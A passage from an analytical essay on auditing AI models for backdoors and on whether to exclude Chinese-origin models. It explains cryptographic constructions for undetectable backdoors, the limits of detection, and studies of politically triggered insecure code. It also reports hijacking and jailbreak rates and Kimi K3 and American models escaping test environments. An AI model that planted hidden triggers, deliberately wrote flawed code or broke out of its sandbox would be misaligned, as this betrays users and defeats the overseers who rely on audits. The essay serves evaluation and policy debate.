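Someone without the weights can compare answers instead. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, put the same questions to a target model and to models from other companies. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, measured how far the target's answers lay from the others on average, and tested whether the gap was larger than chance would explain. As a second check, they had other AI models score the answers for evasiveness and slanted framing. They tested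 DeepSeek-R1 through both DeepSeek's own service and Amazon's, which can help separate what the model learned from what its host adds.

Comparing a model's answers with those of its peers requires no agreed standard of neutrality, which helps on political subjects. Without one, though, the comparison shows only that the model differs from its peers on the subject the auditor chose. It misses any fault that all the models share. It would also miss a hidden trigger unless one of the questions happened to contain it.

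### Checking files and training records

File checks are the most reliable kind of audit but also the narrowest. They can find malicious code and tampering after release, but not what the model has learned.

To look for poisoning in the training data, an auditor needs the data and a record of where it came from. Banerjee and Aarne recommend filters that detect poisoned material and records that an auditor can check. Such records would help investigators who had found a poisoned document to trace it to its source and identify other models trained on it, but they are less likely to lead to the discovery itself. Suppose 250 of a billion training documents are poisoned, the number that was enough to poison a model in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. An inspector who read a million documents at random would have about a 22% chance of seeing at least one of the 250, and would then have to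 recognise it. Clarke and colleagues showed that training on a suspect batch by itself can hide its effect, so an auditor may also need the whole mixture.

Outside auditors rarely get a model's training data or records. The leading Chinese and American developers withhold their training data. An auditor who received seemingly complete records would still depend on the developer's honesty, since a developer that had planted a backdoor could leave out the relevant data.

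### What the TrojAI programme found

The largest public attempt to find out how well such methods work came from IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence community. Its TrojAI programme started in 2020, and its last year included tests on language models in 2024. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report, sum up the results. ("Trojan" is their word for a backdoor.)

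NIST and other evaluators prepared collections of clean and backdoored models and kept the test sets secret. Research teams submitted detectors to identify the backdoored models, and a public leaderboard ranked the detectors. The first rounds used image classifiers, and later rounds covered sentiment analysis, game-playing agents, models that detect malware, and finally large language models. The detectors received a finished model without its training history, which is roughly what a company gets when it downloads one.

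The two main approaches were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis searches the weights for statistical oddities without running the model. It was fast and worked best on small models when the team had similar models known to be clean or backdoored for comparison. It was much less effective on large, complex models because the traces of a backdoor were too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion took far more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. Methods did not transfer easily, and a team that could find backdoors in image classifiers had to do substantial further work before its detector was useful on text.

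The researchers also found trojans that nobody had planted, which they call natural trojans. A model can learn a false shortcut from its data, for example that a grassy background means a cow, and an attacker who discovers the shortcut can exploit it like a trigger. A working trigger therefore proves that the model has a dangerous flaw, but not that the developer or anyone else planted it, whatever country the developer is in.

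The report calls traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. It also describes complete removal as unsolved, because the methods that teams tried could weaken a backdoor, but nobody could be certain that the model was clean afterwards. Matsuoka is slightly more hopeful about removal, citing a specialised form of training that worked better than ordinary safety training even when the defender did not know the trigger.

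Microsoft's scanner, published less than two weeks after the TrojAI report, can detect backdoors in some language models, so the report's verdict on detection is too sweeping if it means that no method works on any of them. But Microsoft tested the scanner on short, fixed triggers in models far smaller than the ones companies now want to buy. There is no published detection rate for triggers based on meaning or context in a model the size of Kimi K3, so the scanner's results don't rebut the TrojAI researchers' pessimism about such cases. The researchers advise organisations to combine several safeguards, including dedicated testing teams, checks on where data and models come from, and monitoring during use.

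### The 2022 theorem on undetectable backdoors

Some backdoors may be impossible for any audit to detect, even with better tools. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this for certain classifiers, using assumptions from cryptography. Classifiers are programs that sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or reject. The paper defines a backdoor as having a secret key that lets its holder flip the classifier's answer on any input by changing that input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one.

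"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two results. The first concerns an auditor who can only send inputs and see the answers. If one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier that this auditor cannot detect. The attacker uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. An added routine treats part of every input as a possible signature and changes the answer if the signature is valid. To find a triggering input by testing, the auditor would have to forge a signature. An auditor who could read the weights might notice the routine, because the construction does not try to hide it.

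The second result covers an auditor who has all the weights and the training data, but it applies to much simpler models. The main example is a network with one hidden layer that decides by the sign of

Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ + *b*ᵢ)),

where *x* is the input, ⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ is a weighted sum of its components, and each *g*ᵢ is a list of random numbers that stays fixed while training adjusts the *w*ᵢ. The attacker draws the *g*ᵢ from a distribution that looks random but has a secret pattern. For the key *k*, every ⟨*g*ᵢ, *k*⟩ lies close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to the input shifts every cosine by half a cycle, which reverses its sign, so the sum changes sign too and the decision flips. Spotting the pattern without the key would be as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that those problems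 are infeasible and base new encryption standards on them.

In this construction, the attacker runs the prescribed training on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A complete and truthful record of the data would therefore not expose the backdoor. Proof that the developer followed the training procedure would not expose it either, unless the proof also covered how the developer generated the random numbers.

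Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) have since shown, in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, that backdoors can also be undetectable under full access in a large class of deep networks where information flows straight from input to output. The backdoored and honest models are so close statistically that even an auditor with unlimited computing power could not reliably tell them apart. Unlike the key in the loan example, this one lets its holder find very different inputs that the network treats as almost the same.

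The theorems show what a malicious developer could do under stated conditions, but they are not evidence that any real model has such a backdoor. The result for full access also concerns networks whose random first layer never changes, while a language model's developer adjusts all the weights over a long period of training. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. They do show that an attacker can rebuild any network so that the usual training method leaves it unchanged, which would protect a signature backdoor. But a customer who tried to tune that network would soon notice that it wasn't learning.

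The theorems also don't imply that every backdoor is undetectable, since researchers have caught dozens of planted ones. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that backdoors made by poisoning data would usually leave traces. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a related limit for attackers who can influence a model only by choosing the labels on its training examples. If training on those examples can teach the model to tell triggers from other inputs, a defender with the weights and the same number of labelled examples can learn the same rule by repeating the process. So if the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, it is also too hard for the model, and the attack fails. In tests on four language models with 7 billion to 9 billion weights, the defender could reconstruct every backdoor that worked.

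Kaneko's proof assumes that the defender has examples of the trigger, which an auditor of an unfamiliar model lacks. It is more useful after an incident, when investigators have examples and want to block every variation. It also leaves out attackers who can choose the random numbers or write the weights directly. A developer can do both, unlike a stranger who posts poisoned text online. The theory therefore gives some support to the precautionary view that the developer's trustworthiness matters more than a stranger's access to the data, but no reason to trust developers from one country over those from another.

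### Why the limits apply to models from every country

Defenders of the empirical position can accept all these limits and still object to an origin rule. Ten thousand random prompts have the same 1% chance of including a one-in-a-million trigger whether the model comes from Moonshot or OpenAI. An American developer, or an intruder in its systems, could use the same cryptographic constructions as a Chinese one. If a clean audit is too weak to clear a Chinese model, it is also too weak to clear an American one, so an agency that accepts only the American model must be relying on something else, such as the developer's motives or the laws it answers to.

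Open weights also give outsiders more to examine. The Microsoft scanner, linear probes and crosscoders all need access to a model's internal workings. With a closed service, independent researchers can usually only send prompts and compare answers, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a backdoor can be hidden in any classifier from someone with only that access. The company that runs the service can examine the model's internals, but its customers have to trust its findings unless it gives outside auditors access. Researchers already have Kimi K3's weights, but only Anthropic can give them the same access to Fable 5.

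## What tests of Chinese models have found

Open weights let researchers examine the internals of Chinese models, but the best-known tests are behavioural. The testers sent prompts and graded the answers. Two American companies, CrowdStrike and Booz Allen Hamilton, reported that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned certain people, places or customers. Advocates of the precautionary position often cite these results because a backdoor would produce the same pattern, but both results are weaker than the headlines about them suggest.

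### Insecure code after politically sensitive words

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested the full DeepSeek-R1 model, which has 671 billion weights, without the filters that DeepSeek may add to its own app and online service. The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. They first told the model that it was an assistant that generates code. They then added phrases unrelated to the task that described the customer, a place or group, or both, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan".

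The model attempted each task five times under each of 121 combinations of phrases, including one with nothing added, producing 30,250 responses. A second language model graded the security of the code from 1 to 5. To check the grader, a CrowdStrike analyst scored 85 responses by hand, and the grader identified vulnerable code correctly 91% of the time.

In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompts had no added phrases, and in 27.2% when the prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

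In a follow-up, the researchers asked for a complete website and put several of these triggers in one prompt about Uyghurs. DeepSeek-R1 built a working site but left the administrator's page and its user data open to anyone. When the researchers repeated the test, every site had severe flaws, and 35% protected passwords weakly or not at all. The flaws were much milder when the researchers asked for a football fan club's website.

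DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always complied. It often wrote a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning, then refused in one line. Because the researchers ran only the model's weights, the refusals must have come from the model itself.

CrowdStrike compared DeepSeek-R1 with two Western open models, but it published the Western models' rates of vulnerable code only for prompts without trigger phrases. Readers therefore cannot tell whether an American model would also write worse code for a Tibetan customer. This is a serious gap, because irrelevant details in a prompt can affect any model's output.

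The Tibet figure is also less certain than it looks. Each combination of phrases received 250 responses, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 without a trigger. If the responses were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time. Even if no phrase had any effect, 120 comparisons would produce three or four such gaps on average. However, chance would not produce larger gaps for Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong in particular. The overall pattern is therefore better evidence than the Tibet figure that people usually quote.

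### Insecure code for American government users

*What's in America's Code?* (2026), by the American defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, reported a similar effect with a different trigger. In May 2026, the company tested four Chinese models and one American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It asked each model to build an internal administration tool, first for an unnamed user and then for a US government agency. In a separate test, it asked for software that a US agency might want but Beijing would oppose, such as a platform for Chinese whistleblowers.

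| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US agency | Refusals of politically sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | −18% | 2% |

Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) points out that Kimi K2.5 also had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five models, below Claude's. Booz Allen nevertheless concludes that Chinese models produced less secure code in general and that country of origin affects code quality. Its data can't support the second claim, because Claude was the only American model tested and the effect of nationality can't be separated from the other differences between Claude and the Chinese models. The four Chinese models also differed greatly from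 one another, so a buyer who relied on these scores would reject Qwen3-Coder and might well choose Kimi.

The technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* shows that the 130% may rest on little data. The main report mentions more than 2,800 trials, and the appendix counts 3,389, but Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities, or about 200 per model. The experiment covered 27 trigger conditions, so an even split would give each model seven or eight scored runs per condition, before any division by task or language. Booz Allen repeated key tests up to 15 times, so the main comparison may include somewhat more runs. Neither document gives a significance test for the 130%.

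Booz Allen says it could not score the other runs because of refusals. That is hard to reconcile with its own figures, since the five models refused only about 35% of tasks on average even when the tasks were politically sensitive. Some of the unscored runs may be audits of existing code, which would produce no new program to score.

The refusal results have a similar problem. To check whether the models were simply unwilling to help American agencies, Booz Allen's staff paired requests about China with matching requests about Russia. According to the appendix, every Chinese model refused the China version and accepted the Russia version every time. This contradicts the table, where DeepSeek V4-Pro's refusal rate is only 8%. Two of the 11 China requests on the published list also have no Russian counterpart. The models probably treat the two countries differently, but not as consistently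 as Booz Allen claims.

Booz Allen saw no model insert a backdoor and says it has no proof that the flaws were deliberate. It also describes them as highly obfuscated and says that standard scanners missed them. But a source at the firm told Fox News that the team had looked for common flaws such as hard-coded passwords, outdated encryption and disabled security checks. Careless programmers commonly make these mistakes, and many scanners check for them.

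Two outside experts gave Fox News different opinions of the study. Lennart Heim, an independent AI researcher formerly at the think tank RAND, found the study credible and its results unsurprising. He thought it "pretty implausible" that Chinese developers had deliberately trained their models to react to these triggers. He suspected their reactions were a side effect of tuning them to follow the Communist Party's line, and expected the difference in security to be small in practice.

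Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and senior research fellow at King's College London, argued that Booz Allen had filled its prompts with political and institutional keywords that could change the output by themselves. He thought a real official was unlikely to announce an employer in this way. He also said the firm had not published enough evidence to establish a cause or generalise about Chinese models. Booz Allen replied that adding specific context is best practice in both defensive and offensive testing.

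The reply is reasonable, since a tester can find a conditional fault only by varying the conditions. Heim added that such triggers should be taken seriously because a coding agent reads the files it works on, which often begin with a licence notice naming the company or agency that owns them. The model could therefore learn who the customer is without being told in a prompt. But neither point addresses Olejnik's complaint about the published evidence.

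It is also unclear whether the staff used the models online or ran local copies. The report lists both among the conditions it varied, but a Booz Allen representative told Fox News that the team had used the Chinese models online instead of downloading them. Heim said that models used online may be more prone to bias. If the online services contributed to the effect, a company that self-hosts the same weights might see less of it.

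Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells AI testing to the government, and the report promotes its expertise in evaluating foreign models. The report also recommends banning Chinese models from government and critical infrastructure and switching to American ones. In 2026 the firm announced a partnership with OpenAI to bring AI into national security work, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Hamilton, OpenAI Team Up to Accelerate Secure AI*. This doesn't make the measurements wrong, but it is a good reason to wait until someone else has repeated them before basing policy on them.

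### Two studies that found no effect

Gerson Kroiz and Aditya Singh tried to repeat CrowdStrike's experiment while on MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, they describe testing the same model with two of CrowdStrike's prominent triggers and a control phrase. They gave it each of 20 tasks five times and had another language model grade the code on the same scale of 1 to 5. They saw no noticeable difference between the triggers and the control.

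They then replaced the general grade with a yes-or-no question about the likely flaw in each task, and ran 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a set of security tests graded by a code scanner instead of a language model. They also checked whether the triggers made DeepSeek-R1 worse at programming in general. Again they found no noticeable difference. In one set of programming problems, the model began refusing only when the prompt said that its employer was affiliated with a "Falun Gong terrorist group".

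This failure to replicate should lower confidence in CrowdStrike's result, but not by much. With 100 responses per trigger, Kroiz and Singh would have had only about a 28% chance of detecting a real rise from 19% to 27.2% at the usual significance level. In one of their experiments, the grader classed about 85% of DeepSeek-R1's code as vulnerable even without a political trigger, compared with CrowdStrike's 19%. That left little room for a trigger to raise the rate. The two teams evidently used very different tasks or definitions of vulnerable code. Kroiz and Singh say that they lack a security background and that CrowdStrike left out details they might have needed.

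*SECDRIFT* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026), a larger, related study, tested whether models write less secure code when a prompt says that the code is for a power grid, a hospital or another critical industry. It tested six models from Meta, Google, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek on nine tasks in eight industries, with five repetitions, and used two code scanners to look for flaws. A seventh model, from OpenAI, returned only empty answers.

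The scanners flagged 14.0% of programs written from neutral prompts and 11.4% of those written from industry prompts, a difference that was not statistically significant. None of the eight industries, which included government and defence, differed significantly from the neutral prompts.

As a control, they also wrote prompts in the same style for online shops and online education, which are not critical industries. The scanners flagged 10.5% of the resulting programs, almost the same rate as for the critical industries, so any small effect of the industry prompts seems to come from their added detail rather than the customer's importance. Neither CrowdStrike nor Booz Allen published a comparable check for most of its triggers, although both experiments included harmless phrases that could have served as one.

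SecDrift doesn't refute either company, however, because its prompts contained no political triggers and it didn't compare American customers with others. It tested DeepSeek-R1, but that model returned code for only 43% of prompts. It also tested Qwen3 32B, which is a different model from Qwen3-Coder.

The study could easily have missed an effect in a single model. If Qwen3 32B alone had produced 130% more flawed programs for one industry, the combined rate for that industry would have risen by about three percentage points, but the study could reliably detect only differences of about nine points or more. The scanners also miss some flaws. When Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran read 90 programs from task types where the scanners had found nothing, they judged 24 vulnerable.

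| Study | Chinese models | What varied in the prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller version | Political groups, places and types of customer | 19% vulnerable, rising to 27.2% with a Tibet trigger |
| Kroiz and Singh | DeepSeek-R1 | Two of CrowdStrike's triggers | No noticeable effect |
| Booz Allen | Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro | US government and politically sensitive customers | From no change to +130% for a US agency |
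| Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran | DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 32B | Industry, without political triggers | No significant effect |

Only Kroiz and Singh tested the same model and triggers as an earlier study. No independent study has confirmed or contradicted the finding that matters most to a government buyer, the one about Qwen3-Coder and American agencies.

In SecDrift, the rate of flagged code among the five models that answered nearly every prompt ranged from 11.6% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to 16.1% for Google's Gemma 3 27B. Qwen3 32B was in the middle at 12.0%, and the two worst models were both American. These are small differences on nine tasks, but they give a buyer no reason to rely on nationality instead of checking how well a particular model writes code.

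### What government testers measured

CAISI has evaluated Chinese models since 2025. The government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The center's evaluations test different things, so a good or bad result in one is weak evidence about what another tests.

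| Models | Date | What the testers reported on | Search for hidden triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several DeepSeek models | September 2025 | Capability, cost, safeguards, hijacking, political alignment, adoption | None reported |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | Capability, political alignment, adoption | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | Capability, cost | None reported |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Capability, hacking, safeguards, hijacking | No |
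| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Hacking, safeguards against hacking | No |

CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models gave the worst results. Agents built on them were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on, which testers call hijacking. When testers used a common jailbreak, wording that gets a model past its safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

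The next two evaluations mainly measured ability. CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, but still behind the leading American models. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. It was cheaper to run than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests. Cost and ability help explain why companies adopt these models, but neither is evidence for or against sabotage.

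The results for GLM-5.2 were more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents, worked on the model. CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open models but not as long as the closed American ones. A buyer who had judged all Chinese models by DeepSeek's results from the year before would have been wrong about GLM-5.2.

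GLM-5.2 had weaker safeguards against misuse. It refused most requests that openly described a malicious hacking task, but it never refused to develop working attacks when the staff presented them as technical exercises. It also answered more sensitive questions about biology than American models did. For these comparisons, the staff left the American companies' additional filters switched on and ran GLM-5.2 with none, as a self-hosting customer would. The results therefore compare products as people use them and do not show how much of the difference comes from the models' training.

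Britain's AI Security Institute joined CAISI to test Kimi K3 a week after its release, before Moonshot had published the weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten tries. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

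Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Kimi K3 also broke out of one of the British institute's test environments, but did not try to break into other companies' websites. American models had escaped in similar ways that summer and then attacked outside organisations. The behaviour is dangerous, but it shows the difficulty of controlling capable agents and does not suggest that Moonshot planted anything in the model.

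None of the published evaluations of Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 included a search for hidden triggers, and the main findings of the two DeepSeek evaluations concern other matters. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model on its own servers, which gave it the access a backdoor scanner needs, but it only sent prompts and measured the responses. Of the defects that Remler, in Just Security, considers measurable, CAISI has reported on hijacking and political alignment in Chinese models, but not on backdoors. These evaluations therefore don't show whether a Chinese model has a backdoor.

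### Political alignment and the language of the prompt

The evidence that Chinese models favour Beijing's views is much stronger than the evidence that they write insecure code, because several groups have found this bias with simple tests. CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking questions on sensitive subjects and measured what share of the Communist Party's talking points its answers agreed with. The average was about 26% in Chinese, as high as for the most censored DeepSeek model, but only 7% in English and lower still in Spanish and Arabic.

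*Controlling information in the age of AI*, however, tested DeepSeek, Qwen and Baidu's Ernie on about 30 political topics and found that the language of the prompt made little difference. Ernie described media and human rights investigations into the camps where China holds Uyghurs as "rumours" spread by hostile forces. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) found that Kimi K3 avoided questions about Xi Jinping and the killings of June 4, 1989. The British and American government testers had not covered these subjects.

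American models also absorb some of this material. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, describes research in which OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. The researchers linked this to Chinese state media in the training data. American developers can introduce this bias without intending it or knowing about it, because much of the Chinese text on the web has passed through Beijing's censorship. Chinese developers add to the bias by tuning their models to comply with Chinese law. Excluding those developers would remove the bias that comes from tuning but not the bias that comes from training data.

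Developers can sometimes remove the bias. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that the American company CTGT distilled a new model from DeepSeek's without passing on the censorship. CrowdStrike, however, found that a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs often had even stronger biases than R1, even though it was based on Llama, an American model from Meta. Whether distillation removes a bias probably depends on which outputs the developer selects for training, so a company would have to test its own version.

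### How censorship training can resemble sabotage

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model to write insecure code, and suggests that the flaw is an unintended effect of censorship. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that might undermine national unity, so DeepSeek may have trained its model to respond negatively to subjects such as Falun Gong. These negative responses may then have carried over to programming. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases where training a model on one narrow behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated tasks.

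There is some evidence that DeepSeek and Qwen3 treat sensitive subjects differently from others, even when the final answer gives no sign of it. According to CEIAS, a research institute in Central Europe that studies Asia, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara compared DeepSeek's internal reasoning with its final answers. Sensitive facts appeared in the reasoning, but the model omitted or rewrote them in the answer. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese journalism and propaganda, found that Qwen3 produced rules for itself when a question concerned China, such as to keep the answer positive.

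Booz Allen recorded a case that may show the second step. MiniMax M2.5 was asked for air-defence software and, in its reasoning, quoted a rule against helping with military systems. It debated whether to refuse, then wrote the program. The code was worse than usual, with six references to software libraries that do not exist. A conflict between a rule and a request may make a model's answer worse, but a single example cannot establish that the conflict caused these errors.

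This looks the same as a backdoor to a tester who sees only prompts and answers. Counting vulnerable programs cannot establish whether someone put the behaviour there on purpose, but the details fit an accident better than a plan. Someone planting a backdoor would want it to respond to customers worth attacking and to produce working code with a flaw that is hard to notice and easy to exploit. In one of CrowdStrike's examples, the Tibet trigger produced a payment program that was not valid code. DeepSeek-R1 also refused nearly half of the requests for Falun Gong, which would draw attention to the trigger. And a rise in the share of vulnerable programs from 19% to 27.2% would be too small for an attacker to rely on.

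The Qwen3-Coder result is harder to explain as a side effect of censorship. China does not ban discussion of American federal agencies, and managing user accounts is not a political subject. A 130% effect on an American government customer would also be more useful to a spy. Tuning for the Party's line may have caused the result, as Heim suggests, but so may a small sample or an ordinary reaction to extra wording.

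Booz Allen could help settle this by publishing data it probably already has. Its triggers included a Chinese government agency, an American bank and a local restaurant, but it published no comparable scores for them. If Qwen3-Coder also wrote worse code for the restaurant, the extra wording would be the likely cause. A larger test would be urgent if the model wrote worse code for American agencies and better code for Chinese ones.

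The cause of the flaw matters less to a company deciding whether to use the model, because a hacker can exploit an accidental flaw as easily as a planted one. The company can test the model with its own customers' names and compare the results with those from neutral prompts, as CrowdStrike advises. A government deciding whether to trust the developer's other models has more reason to care about the cause. A developer that planted one flaw would probably plant others where testers are less likely to look, while an accident would mainly show poor quality control.

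CrowdStrike's researchers concede that these political biases were somewhat easy to anticipate, so finding them is little evidence that testers would find a trigger that someone made hard to guess on purpose.

### The absence of a documented backdoor

Rest of World reported in August 2026, according to Shopifreaks, that nobody had publicly documented a backdoor in a major Chinese model. A month earlier, Semafor had written that no solid evidence supported officials' fears of one. The closest exception is still the text that an outsider placed in DeepSeek's training data.

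The lack of reported backdoors in Chinese open models is fairly good evidence against crude ones that activate often. These models have had hundreds of millions of downloads, and many of their users are programmers who read the code they get back. If a popular model often inserted serious flaws for an ordinary type of customer, someone would probably have noticed. The lack of reports is weak evidence against a rare trigger aimed at a few targets, because the published government evaluations did not look for one and the available scanners work best on short, fixed trigger phrases in much smaller models.

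The public record may also be incomplete. The House Homeland Security Committee report has a classified annex, and its authors received classified briefings. But in its five main findings, the report does not allege that anyone has discovered a backdoor. A company cannot weigh any secret evidence it has not seen, and the chairmen had good reason to mention a confirmed case if they could.

In a more recent incident, closer to what officials fear, researchers reported that some Qwen models had contacted Alibaba's servers without permission. Colville wrote in *Closing in on Mythos 5* (November 2026) that follow-up research suggested this was probably accidental. A model might learn its developer's web addresses from examples in its training data. But an accidental connection could harm a company handling secrets as much as a deliberate one.

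## Which models an origin rule would exclude

A company that wanted to avoid Qwen after the reports about Alibaba's servers would have to decide what counts as Qwen. Alibaba publishes the original weights. Other developers fine-tune them and release the results under new names, and some train different models on text generated by Qwen. Supporters of the empirical position argue that an origin rule would exclude nearly all models if a government applied it consistently and followed every such connection, but this is true of only some origin rules.

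### Four definitions of adversary origin

From narrow to broad, a rule could define adversary origin in four ways:

- A developer rule excludes a model if its developer is in an adversary state or under that state's control.
- A weights rule adds any model that someone made by modifying such a developer's weights.
- An outputs rule adds any model that learned from text or data that those models produced.
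- A components rule excludes a model if any component or contributor came from an adversary state.

The table applies these rules to the Chinese models discussed so far and to some American products. Composer is Cursor's own coding model, Nemotron is Nvidia's family of open models, and gpt-oss-120b is an open-weight model from OpenAI.

| Rule | What it would newly exclude | What it would leave | What a buyer would have to find out |
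|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5 | Composer 2, Nemotron 3 Ultra, gpt-oss-120b, models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral | Who released the model and who controls that company |
| Weights | Composer 2 and 2.5 | Nemotron 3 Ultra, gpt-oss-120b, the leading closed American models | Which base model the developer started from |
| Outputs | Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | Possibly gpt-oss-120b and the closed American models, whose training data is secret | What wrote the training data |
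| Components | Practically everything else | Probably nothing | The history of every part and contributor |

A rule based on the developer's country is the easiest to apply, although Crypto AG's customers could not find out who controlled their supplier. Oddly, it would also exclude the smaller DeepSeek model that CrowdStrike tested, which was built on Meta's Llama, but admit Composer 2, which was built on a Moonshot model.

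### Composer 2, an American product on a Chinese base

Anysphere launched Composer 2 in March 2026 as its own coding model and did not mention Kimi K2.5 in the announcement. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* describes how the base model was identified within hours. A developer who goes by Fynn sent Cursor's traffic through a local proxy, a program that records whatever passes through it. One request contained the model's internal name, which began "kimi-k2p5-rl". The previous version of Composer had blocked this kind of interception, and Cursor soon blocked it again. An executive confirmed the connection, and one of the founders said that not disclosing it had been a mistake.

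Cursor's use of Kimi K2.5 was legitimate. Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, and said Cursor accessed the model through Fireworks AI, an American hosting company, under an authorised commercial partnership.

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains why Cursor chose Kimi as its base model. Cursor compared candidates on how well they predicted the company's own code, their programming knowledge and how well they tracked a program's state, and also considered how efficiently each would run. It then retrained Kimi on data that was mostly code and on tasks that imitate real Cursor sessions.

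There were few Western alternatives at the time. VentureBeat judged Meta's Llama 4 models weak and noted that Google's largest Gemma 3 model had only 27 billion weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was stronger, but it uses about 5 billion weights per token, compared with 32 billion for Kimi K2.5. Some developers also believed it lost abilities when heavily retrained.

A developer rule would allow Composer 2, because its developer, Anysphere, is American and now belongs to SpaceX. A weights rule would exclude it, though Cursor's heavy retraining could be grounds for an exemption. A Cursor executive said that about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. For Composer 2.5, Cursor's *Composer* puts the company's share of the computing at 85%. A rule that exempted models owing less than a fifth of their computing to an adversary's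 base would therefore exclude Composer 2 and admit Composer 2.5, although both start from the same Kimi checkpoint.

The share of computing is a poor measure of safety in any case, because no known percentage guarantees that a particular backdoor has gone.

Cursor may soon leave the category. It told the two House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. The company is also training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX's AI division. That model would pass a weights rule but might not pass an outputs rule if Cursor trains it on Composer's outputs.

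The choice of definition matters for Cursor's customers too. Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk* reports that the Trump administration is considering making American companies disclose publicly that they use Chinese models. A bank whose programmers use Composer would have to disclose this if the rule defined a model's origin by its weights, but not if it defined origin by the developer. The bank could not have known it was using Chinese weights until Fynn looked at the traffic.

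### American models that learned from Chinese ones

Nvidia pretrained *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) from scratch on 20 trillion tokens, so it would pass a rule based on where a model's weights came from. But its technical report describes the use of Chinese models throughout training. Nvidia trained it to use a command line on about 370,000 sample conversations in which DeepSeek-V3.2 carried out the tasks. DeepSeek models also wrote the answers in 3.7 million mathematical examples. MiniMax and GLM models produced examples of difficult web searches, and a Qwen model summarised 5.4 million court cases for the pretraining data.

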